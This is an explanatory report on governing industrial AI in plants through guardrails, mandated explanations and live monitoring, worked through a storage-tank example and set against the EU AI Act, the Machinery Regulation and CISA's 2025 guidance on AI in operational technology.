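# Guardrails, mandated explainability and live monitoring of AI in industry

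## Industrial AI and the three tools used to govern it

Industrial AI is machine learning and related software used in factories, process plants and utilities such as waterworks and power stations. Most of its uses are routine. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, says the common uses around robots are defect detection, quality inspection, process optimisation and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will need repair). Elsewhere, AI software advises control-room operators, and in some plants it sets flows, temperatures or speeds itself.

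Mistakes in this software can damage equipment or injure people, and plants have three tools to govern it. A guardrail is a mechanism outside the AI model that allows, blocks, alters or overrides the model's actions while it runs. An explanation shows a person why the AI gave a particular output, and some laws require one. Live monitoring means measuring the AI's inputs, outputs and results during operation and acting when they leave set bounds. What these tools can achieve depends on where in the plant the AI is used and how much it may do without a person.

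### Plant control, level by level

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that measures and controls physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. Most OT consists of control loops. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US standards institute NIST, a sensor in each loop measures a property of the process, a controller compares the reading with a target (the set point) and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve or motor applies it. Loops can nest, so that one supplies the set point of another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

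This report uses a storage tank as its running example. The tank has a floor area of 10 m², and its liquid level must not exceed 9 m. A pump fills it through an inlet valve. An AI controller sets a target inflow between zero and 0.1 m³/s, and a conventional controller adjusts the pump to deliver it. An independent trip with its own level sensor closes the inlet valve if the level gets too high. A second AI system uses the pump's records to predict when the pump will fail.

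At full inflow, with nothing draining out, the level rises by 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 m/s, so an empty tank reaches the limit in 900 seconds (15 minutes). If the trip fires at a level of *h* metres, and the sensor, logic and valve together need *T* seconds to stop the flow, the liquid peaks no higher than *h* + 0.01*T* metres. A trip that takes 20 seconds therefore has to fire at 8.8 m or lower.

Larger plants run many such loops under layers of supervision. The widely accepted Purdue model numbers these layers from 0 to 5. The table below follows the version in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, and adds the parts of the tank.

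| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The devices supply data for training models and spotting deviations | Level sensor, pump, inlet valve |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection or load balancing | Conventional controller that holds the pump at the chosen flow |
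| 2: local supervisory | SCADA systems, distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | AI controller that chooses the inflow |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings), manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators | AI system that predicts pump failures |
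| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Workflow optimisation, joint analysis of plant and office data | Planning of deliveries |

A PLC is an industrial computer that runs a control program over and over. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) lets a control centre run equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline, while a distributed control system coordinates the local controllers of a single site, such as a refinery.

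According to CISA's late 2025 account, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5. That boundary is already moving, at least in research. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) placed language-model agents directly above the ordinary controls of a simulated chemical plant, where the agents could change set points and start standby pumps. The tank's AI controller also goes further than the model in the table's level 2 entry, because it acts rather than only raising an alert.

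### Advisory AI, closed-loop AI and the safety system

Advisory AI only recommends. Closed-loop AI changes the process without a person approving each change. The tank has one of each: the pump predictor is advisory and the inflow controller is closed-loop. (Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any arrangement in which the output feeds back into the input. A thermostat is closed-loop in that sense and contains no AI at all.)

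In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that AI in industrial control still acts mainly as decision support or as an add-on to conventional controls. They want an AI agent to write and install the control program itself. In their demonstration, an agent did this for a small sorting line, with three coloured lights standing in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm, and nobody intervened after the opening instruction. The program it installed then drove the lights using fixed logic. Such an agent is hard to classify because it is not in the loop when the actuator moves, yet no person approved the program that moves it. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) puts this kind of engineering work in its own category, separate from AI that perceives or estimates and AI that computes control actions.

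*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking what language models recommend in industrial plants, divides authority more finely, into three levels. At the lowest level, a model may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling someone more senior. At the middle level, it may propose bounded corrections for a person to approve. At the highest, it may take actions from a predefined set, within a fixed operating range and hard safety limits. A model's authority can shrink during an incident, for instance when measurements become doubtful, but the model cannot gain authority by claiming that the situation calls for it.

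Advice can also do harm. Misra and colleagues distinguish a model's diagnosis from the action it recommends. A model may correctly recognise that a reactor has lost cooling but recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. A person who accepts the diagnosis may well accept the step too.

The two AI systems on the tank differ in the harm their mistakes can cause. If the pump predictor raises a false alarm, the plant replaces a sound pump; if it misses a failure, filling stops. Both mistakes cost money, but neither overfills the tank, whereas a mistake by the inflow controller can. When the level is 8 m and the inflow is at its maximum, an operator has 100 seconds to notice and step in, which is why CISA and its partners urge particular caution with AI that directly influences control.

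Plants with serious hazards add a safety instrumented system as that last defence, rather than leaving it to the operator or the ordinary controls. NIST describes such a system as sensors, logic and final elements (valves, for example) that bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. A safe state is a condition in which the equipment does no harm, such as a closed inlet valve. The tank's trip is a small system of this kind. It is valuable because it is independent of the ordinary controls and should keep working when they fail. Engineers used to ensure this by keeping the two systems completely physically separate. Some newer products combine control and safety functions, or let the two exchange data, though the safety part must still comply with the process-industry standard IEC 61511. Each plant's trip therefore needs to be checked for independence from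 the AI.

The simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz makes the chain of command explicit. A command passes through four stages:

1. the ordinary controller's request
2. any change that the AI agent makes to it
3. any override from the safety system
4. what the equipment actually does

The agents cannot change the trip thresholds or bypass a trip. On the tank, the AI controller might set the inflow to 0.1 m³/s, and the trip might replace this with zero. If the valve sticks, though, liquid keeps flowing in. Vyas and Mercangöz built in faults of this sort, such as a vent that has lost capacity when the safety logic orders it fully open. Their simulation makes the safety system look better than it would in a real plant in one respect, because the simulated trips use the true state of the process, whereas a real trip relies on its own sensor.

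Vyas and Mercangöz point out that set-point limits, which restrict the AI's commands, do not ensure that the process stays within safe bounds afterwards. Suppose the plant caps the tank's inflow at 0.01 m³/s, a tenth of the maximum. Starting from 5 m, with the outlet shut, the level still passes 9 m after 4,000 seconds, a little over an hour. An effective guardrail must account for the level as well as the command.

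### When each tool acts, and who responds

A guardrail can act before a flow starts or while it is under way. A safety filter checks each inflow that the AI controller proposes against a model of the tank, and lowers it if the level would otherwise go too high. The trip cuts off a flow already under way based on the measured level, whatever the AI commands. Trips are much older than industrial AI, but one that overrides an AI controller fits the definition of a guardrail. Both respond automatically, and people come in afterwards to find the cause and restart the process. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026), which deals with AI agents in general, also counts mechanisms that delay an action or pass it to a person as guardrails. On the tank, a delay is safe only if the inflow stops in the meantime.

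An explanation informs a person but does not control the equipment. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies, defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". One explanation may not suit every audience, because developers want help finding faults, users want to know how far to rely on the system, and providers may need to show that they comply with the law.

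With advisory AI, people can read the explanation before they act. A maintenance planner who sees that a pump failure is forecast because of rising vibration can have someone check the bearing before deciding whether to order a new pump. Closed-loop AI has usually changed the flow before anyone reads the explanation, so the explanation mostly helps the engineer who investigates afterwards. CISA and its partners distinguish explainability, which concerns the reasons for a single decision, from transparency, which concerns how a system works as a whole. They consider it an open question whether current techniques for either are adequate for OT.

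The pump predictor monitors the pump, whereas live monitoring of AI checks the predictor itself: whether its inputs still resemble its training data, whether its forecasts have become erratic, and whether the pumps it flagged turned out to be faulty. CISA and its partners outline such a set-up for a maintenance predictor that can read plant data but not change anything. A statistical test identifies outlying forecasts, operators see the results, ideally on their existing screens, and a log records every input and output with a timestamp. Monitoring takes place both during operation and afterwards. Some evidence arrives late, since nobody can score a forecast of a failure 30 days ahead until the 30 days have passed.

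Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, use a wider definition that takes in any measurement of an AI system after it goes into use. Their report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and has generative AI mainly in view. It sorts monitoring into six kinds:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
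- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure
- whether it complies with the rules
- what its large-scale effects are

The first matters most for the tank, because drift shows up there. Drift is a change in the process or its data that makes a trained model less accurate.

Responsibility for responding to problems is less settled for monitoring than for guardrails. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to monitor and what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. One answer, which CISA recommends, is to set thresholds at which the plant falls back to non-AI control. A monitor that triggers this fallback automatically is in effect a guardrail, but if it only feeds a dashboard, someone has to be watching and have the authority to act.

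### Aims, controls, evidence and the word "guarantee"

Koch distinguishes between an aim of AI governance, the means of achieving it and the evidence that the means worked, which discussions of the subject often conflate. For the tank, the governance aim is that it never overfills. The trip is the technical control, and the evidence might be a record from the last test showing how long the valve took to close.

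Koch proposes writing each control as a list of seven items so that an engineer can inspect it, rather than leaving it as an aim: who acts, what the action is, what it affects, under what condition, what the control then decides, what evidence it leaves and who is responsible for it. A rule for the tank might let the AI controller set the inflow as long as the predicted level stays below 8.8 m. Otherwise, the safety filter would lower the inflow and log the change. The plant's process safety engineer would be responsible for the rule.

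A guardrail suits only cases where the harm has to be stopped before the action, the relevant facts can be measured in time and the rule is precise, as with the tank's level limit. Koch's example of a poor fit is a requirement that an AI purchasing agent rank suppliers fairly, which he leaves to design, audit and human review. The method is a proposal with one worked case, and nobody has yet tested it in a plant. But its central warning, that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while the AI it runs has no meaningful guardrails, does not depend on such a test.

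The word "guarantee" hides a similar confusion, because a supplier who guarantees that the tank is safe may mean any of three things.

The strictest guardrail is a proof under stated assumptions. If the inflow never exceeds 0.1 m³/s, the trip's sensor reads correctly and the flow stops within 20 seconds of the level reaching 8.8 m, then the liquid never rises above 9 m. This holds for every command the AI controller could issue, and nobody needs to understand the AI to rely on it. Simplex designs use the same idea, letting an unverified controller run only while a trusted module can keep the process safe or hand over to a verified fallback. The guarantee no longer holds if an assumption fails. Not every automatic check is a proof. Misra and colleagues state that a pass in their framework means only that one proposed action met one version of one plant's encoded rules.

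A statistical bound is weaker and is based on observation. Suppose engineers test the trip 300 times and the valve closes every time. They can state with 95% confidence that the chance of failure on any one demand is below 1%, provided that the tests are independent and resemble real emergencies. The valve may still fail on the next demand. The standard IEC 61508 uses limits on failure of this kind to grade safety functions into four safety integrity levels.

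The third meaning is that people followed a procedure for assessing the risks, reviewing the design, training the operators and keeping the logs. An auditor can confirm that they did so without finding out how fast the valve closes.

In practice, the three tools depend on one another. The proof for the tank assumes that the flow stops within 20 seconds. Only tests of the real valve can support that figure, and those tests stay current only if the maintenance crew keeps to its schedule.

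## What European law requires

Two European Union (EU) laws cover most of the AI described above. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and reserves its heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) sets health and safety requirements for machines, from chainsaws to robot cells, including some for machines that learn. In July 2026 lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which changed how the two laws interact.

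As of December 2026, almost none of the duties described below bind anyone. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but a few days earlier the Omnibus had postponed the high-risk duties. Lawmakers said they postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that supervise companies and check products were late.

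| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, without the high-risk duties |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as those in water supply or staff management |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as pressure equipment; new AI requirements for machinery |

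The Machinery Regulation's application date of 20 January 2027 looks firm. A correction in 2023 set that date, and the Omnibus did not change it when it amended other parts of the regulation.

If a supplier lawfully sells even one unit of an AI system before the high-risk duties start, the Omnibus lets it keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Plants keep equipment for a long time, so this exemption could last many years past the deadlines. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new plant data counts as a significant design change.

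### Which AI systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. First, it can be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts or pressure equipment, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. Second, it can have a use listed in Annex III. The systems on that list that matter most to industry are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and systems that manage workers.

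For plant equipment, both routes usually depend on the term "safety component". A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The Omnibus narrows the term, so that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. This excludes AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control. However, any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, which reverses much of the narrowing.

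A supplier can therefore influence the result of the first test by how it describes its product, but has much less influence over the second. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with household gas appliances. AI that tunes combustion for efficiency has no safety purpose, yet it is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The Commission issued the draft in May 2026, before the Omnibus, and does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final version would not be binding. The Commission acknowledges in a companion chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

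The new wording leaves it unclear whether an optimiser counts as a safety component if its failure could endanger only property, for example by flooding an empty warehouse. The definition of a safety component includes danger to property, but the clause that brings optimisers back in mentions only health and safety.

### Guardrails in the AI Act

The Act divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. A company that builds an AI controller for its own plant is both a provider and a deployer.

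Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, add any that monitoring later reveals, and adopt measures against them. Under the Act, removing or reducing risks through the system's design comes first, then controls for the risks that remain, then information and training. On the tank, an AI controller that takes the liquid level into account would rank above an added alarm, and the alarm above a warning in the manual. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance.

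Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context, but the article sets no response time. For the tank, a stop button is of little use unless somebody presses it well within the 100 seconds available at 8 m.

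Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state accuracy figures in the instructions, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers can achieve this resilience through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a guardrail outside the AI model, but it is optional. These articles also set no maximum failure rate, unlike safety standards such as IEC 61508. They mainly require a procedure. A provider may well support that procedure with a proof or test statistics, but it can also choose thresholds that are easy to pass.

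### Explanations for plants and for individuals

The Act contains two duties to explain, which benefit different people. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and explain how to collect and read its logs. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable". The Act does not prescribe a technique, so a provider may offer feature attributions, an interpretable model or just good documentation.

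Article 86 gives a right to individuals. Someone affected by a decision may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The right has several limits:

- The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree.
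- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Systems under point 2 of Annex III, which is critical infrastructure, are exempt.

Article 86 exempts AI in waterworks and power grids. It also does not cover AI in regulated products, because those products fall under Annex I. As a result, the article gives nobody a right to an explanation of what AI did to a pump, a boiler or a robot, even after an injury.

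For workers, Article 86 covers only decisions about them as employees. Annex III includes AI that recruits staff, influences promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, or evaluates performance. A machinist whose employer cuts her shifts based on an AI rating can demand an explanation of the rating's role. Article 86 does not entitle a control-room operator to an explanation of why the AI opened a valve, though the employer may have that information under Article 13.

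Two other rights help a little. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the Omnibus leaves in place for personal data, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. This right often does not apply when a supervisor genuinely makes the final decision.

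The Omnibus postpones the sections that classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties, but Article 86 is in another chapter and formally applies already. Since the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III start on 2 December 2027, it probably has no practical effect before then.

### Monitoring, logs and incident reports

Providers and deployers also have monitoring duties. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime (Article 12), so that people can trace risky situations and monitor its performance. The provider or deployer, whichever controls the logs, must keep them for at least six months.

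Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This helps settle who responds to an alarm, which Rao and colleagues' workshop participants often found unclear.

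Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data from the plants that use its product. Lawmakers first planned a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation, though this also makes plans harder to compare.

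Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Providers generally have 15 days after they become aware of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include injury and serious harm to property or the environment.

If the AI controller on the tank were high-risk and caused a damaging overflow, Article 73 would require the provider to report it to an authority. If the controller instead commanded full inflow at 8.8 m and the trip shut the valve, no harm would follow. The episode would be a valuable warning to the plant, but it would not be a serious incident, so Article 73 would not require a report. It might appear in the log, and the plant might have to tell the provider. The Act also sets no interval for checking a model and no limit on how long drift may go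 unnoticed.

### Machinery leaves the directly applicable regime

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. For products in Section A, such as pressure equipment, the high-risk duties apply directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few articles of the Act apply, and each sector's own law has to incorporate the requirements. The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B.

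To fill this gap, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, detailed rules it makes under powers from Parliament and the Council, that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its requirements on quality management, log-keeping, post-market monitoring and incident reports (Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73), with a level of protection consistent with the Act's. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if they extend the period. The Commission has reportedly begun work on one, but no draft appears to be public as of early December 2026.

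The list omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires a factory that uses a machine with a high-risk AI safety component to appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and inform its workers. Those duties no longer apply once machinery is in Section B. A delegated act under the Machinery Regulation is unlikely to restore them, because that law covers those who make and sell machines. The factory's duties would instead come from general workplace safety law.

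The Machinery Regulation already contains rules on AI, though it rarely uses the term. Annex III, section 1.2.1, sets requirements for control systems. In every machine, faults in hardware or logic must not create hazardous situations, and neither must reasonably foreseeable attacks or human errors. A machine that learns may not change its own settings or rules where that could be dangerous. If the tank's pump and controls were supplied as one machine, the AI would not be allowed to change the trip from 8.8 m to 8.95 m through learning.

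The Machinery Regulation adds three requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must survive for one year.
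- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.

The first of these is in effect a legal duty to have a guardrail or a design that makes one unnecessary. This duty suits mobile robots, which can leave their defined space, better than pumps, which can do harm while staying within their task.

The decision records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The same restriction applies to a separate log of interventions and safety-software versions, which covers five years. This section gives no access to injured workers, safety representatives or insurers. A plant that wants to learn from its near misses needs to keep its own records.

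A less noticed provision, section 1.1.6 on ergonomics, requires designers, where relevant, to adapt a self-evolving machine so that it communicates its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". Article 13 of the AI Act, by contrast, does not guarantee that an explanation comes before the action or that it reaches the person standing next to the machine.

### The dispute over machinery

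The move was made because, according to the Omnibus, applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps" and the nature of the sector justified a simpler framework. In a robot cell, for example, an AI camera may detect people and stop the robot. Under the old arrangement, the cell's manufacturer would have had to assess its risks under two laws, keep records under two rules with different retention periods, and follow two sets of standards.

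Industry representatives also object to uncertainty in machinery law. In *Short information*, a notice from the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, they complain of the term "self-evolving" that "it has not yet been finally clarified what this means", and they expect the doubt to affect software design and security architecture. The complaint is fair, because although a model that keeps learning in the plant is plainly self-evolving, the wording does not clearly cover a model that is trained once and then frozen, which most suppliers could use instead. Moving machinery out of the AI Act does not resolve this uncertainty.

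*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), by two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, sets out the trade unions' case. It describes a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The unions want assurance that such systems have passed proper tests and that people can investigate their failures. They fear that the delegated act will weaken the safeguards, and they point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not contain.

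They also reject the premise that the AI Act duplicates effort, because it already had ways to avoid this. The text of the Act supports them. Articles 8, 9 and 17 let manufacturers build the AI checks into the risk and quality procedures they already run, and the European Commission wrote in its May draft that this would avoid duplicated effort. But the Commission's guidance on how to do so is not due until August 2027, so manufacturers had little reason yet to count on it.

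Ståhl and Romani's most testable claim is that the Machinery Regulation "contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations". The table compares the two laws.

| Subject | AI Act, high-risk systems | Machinery Regulation, as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Continues throughout the system's life (Art. 9) | Before sale, including hazards from foreseeable self-evolving behaviour |
| Training data | Quality criteria and checks for bias (Art. 10) | No counterpart |
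| Records | Event logs, kept for at least six months (Arts 12, 19) | Safety-related decisions for one year; interventions and safety-software versions for five |
| Explanation | Deployers can interpret the output (Art. 13) | Operators learn what the machine will do and why, where relevant |
| Human control | People can override and stop the system (Art. 14) | Correction possible at all times; nothing may prevent a stop once commanded |
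| Robustness | Accuracy, resilience and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Faults and foreseeable attacks must not create hazards; no accuracy figures |
| After sale | Monitoring plan and deadlines for incident reports (Arts 72, 73) | General product-safety duties, none specific to AI |

The unions' claim is too strong as worded. Section 1.2.1 was clearly written with learning machines in mind, and its rules on records and explanations go further than the AI Act in some respects. But the unions are largely right if their claim depends on the word "equivalent". Machinery law has no rules on training data and does not require accuracy figures or AI-specific monitoring after sale. Its most specific provisions may not apply to a frozen model at all.

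If the forklift's braking AI counts as self-evolving, the machine must record its safety-related decisions, so the data that Ståhl and Romani's driver lacked should exist. The driver still could not demand the data; a national authority would have to request them. The AI Act would not have given the driver a right to the logs either, but it could have left them with the employer, who could have used them to investigate.

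The unions also speak of a two-year limbo until August 2028, but machinery would have waited just as long if it had stayed in Section A, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to that date for all Annex I products, a year later than in the original law. Machines will come under section 1.2.1 from January 2027, well before the AI duties reach pressure equipment. The unions' argument is stronger for the period after 2028, when the result depends on a text that nobody outside the Commission seems to have seen, and on employers' duties that no longer fit in it.

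### Checks before sale, surveillance and penalties

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Who carries it out depends on the route:

- **Critical infrastructure.** Providers of AI for waterworks and power grids assess themselves.
- **Products in Section A.** The manufacturer follows the procedure in the law for that product, and the AI requirements become part of it. Where that law lets manufacturers assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards, they may still do so, but only if they also apply harmonised standards or EU common specifications for all the AI requirements.
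- **Machinery.** Safety components with self-evolving machine learning that ensures a safety function always go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. For some other categories, including presence detectors and logic units for safety functions, manufacturers can assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards.

Self-assessment is not yet practical for Section A products because most of the harmonised standards it depends on are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management. Standards for the technical requirements, such as robustness and human oversight, are still in development after European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The gap also affects machinery manufacturers, who can use the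 AI Act's standards until their own exist.

After a machine is sold, the Machinery Regulation requires national market surveillance authorities to evaluate it if they have sufficient reason to believe it presents a risk. If the machine breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct it within a reasonable period. If the company fails to do so, the authority has the machine withdrawn, recalled or restricted, and informs the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. An authority can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. That power matters for AI, which may fail in situations that the drafters of the requirements did not foresee.

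The AI Act caps fines for breaches of most high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, and the Omnibus extends this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The Act sets no fixed ceiling for breaches of Article 86, so the penalty for refusing a worker an explanation depends on national law.

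Member states set their own penalties for machinery infringements. These must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and may include criminal penalties for serious infringements. Member states had to notify the Commission of their rules by 20 October 2026. Moving machinery out of the AI Act therefore replaces one EU-wide ceiling on penalties with 27 national regimes, some of which could be harsher.

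### Classifying the tank's two AI systems

If, in the first case, the tank holds drinking water at a waterworks, the relevant route to high-risk status is Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's note on the draft guidelines, calls this route a "narrow gateway". The pump predictor almost certainly falls outside it. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, treats a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines as not high-risk because it does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently.

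The inflow controller is harder to classify. Its purpose is automation, so its classification depends on whether its failure would endanger anyone, and the Commission's examples support either answer. The Commission excludes AI that optimises an electricity grid, because other systems handle the core safety functions, but includes AI that adjusts traffic lights, because it acts directly on something that can hurt people. The controller also acts directly on something that can hurt people, but like the grid optimiser it has a separate safeguard, an independent trip that is meant to stop its mistakes from causing an overflow.

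A supplier would argue that a controller with a sound, independent trip is not high-risk. That is the likelier reading, but a cautious supplier would not rely on it before the final guidelines appear, because the controller can still cause overflows when the trip fails. Suppose the controller wrongly holds the inflow high ten times a year, and the trip fails on 1% of demands, the upper limit from the 300 successful tests described earlier. The tank would then overflow 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 times a year, or about once a decade. The Commission's draft for regulated products defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and these overflows would be such an increase.

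The design of the trip can affect whether the AI is high-risk. If the plant removed the trip and relied on the AI to respect the 9 m limit, the AI would perform the safety function itself and would be high-risk. An AI that replaced the trip's level sensor would probably be high-risk too, since the Commission lists an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk. Plants therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep AI out of the trip.

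Now suppose the tank holds a flammable solvent at a chemical plant. An overflow would be far more dangerous, but Annex III no longer applies because the plant does not supply water, gas, heating or electricity. The controller could then be high-risk only through the product route. If it comes as part of the pump set, it belongs to a machine, but it ensures no safety function, so it falls outside the machine-learning categories that need a notified body. It is therefore probably not high-risk by this route either. Section 1.2.1 would still apply to it as part of the machine's control system. The EU's major-accident rules would apply to the site, but they date from 2012 and do not mention AI.

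The solvent plant's predictor is also not a safety component as long as it monitors only the pump. It could become one if the plant used the same software to warn when the trip's inlet valve wears out, because the European Commission's draft for regulated products counts detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own examples for infrastructure. If the draft's reading survives, an advisory system with no control over the process could be a safety component even though the AI that fills the tank is not.

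## Government guidance and laws outside the European Union

Some governments outside the EU have passed laws that apply to AI in plants, and others have published non-binding advice. The advice tends to be more specific about equipment. On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance on AI in OT, which is the source of the table of plant levels above. The agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote the guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, with contributions from companies including BP and Cisco.

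### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

The guidance advises plant owners to check, before buying AI, whether established technology already does the job. The US NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarises the advice as adopting AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. In the guidance's fictional example, a company that wants AI to predict generator failures sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, so it can later judge whether the AI was worth having.

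**Human approval.** CISA and its partners advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. This is easy with advisory AI, because the plant can put the recommendations through its usual procedure for approving changes. It is harder with closed-loop AI. If the tank's controller chooses a new inflow every minute, somebody has to approve 1,440 set points a day, and will probably soon approve them out of habit. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest involving a person selectively, based on a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state. On the tank, the controller might need approval only above 7 m, or when two level sensors disagree. At 7 m and full inflow, the operator has 200 seconds before the level reaches the limit, twice as long as at 8 m.

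The thresholds for returning to non-AI control should cover both performance and safety, but the guidance gives no figures for them. The plant also has to include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in its safety procedures and incident plans. Manual control works as a fallback only if people can still run the process by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode that skill. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses.

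**Logging.** Logs of inputs and outputs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell whether the AI or an engineer changed a set point. The guidance does not specify how long to keep these logs.

**Data flows.** The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. Where data must cross into the business network, they recommend one-way transfers and intermediate stores that the plant can audit. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no direct route to the equipment. This arrangement suits the pump predictor, which only needs readings. The inflow controller has to send commands back, so it must either run inside the plant's network or have a way in. The guidance's strongest protection is therefore least available to the inflow controller, which can do the most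 damage.

The agencies give their firmest warning about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They reason that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. This advice would rule out a language model that decides whether the tank's inlet valve closes, but not one that summarises alarms for an operator.

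The agencies are less sure about explanations. They advise operators to ask for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions and to explore interpretable models where possible, but they leave open whether explanation tools are adequate for OT. A plant that follows their advice should therefore not let its safety depend on an explanation being right.

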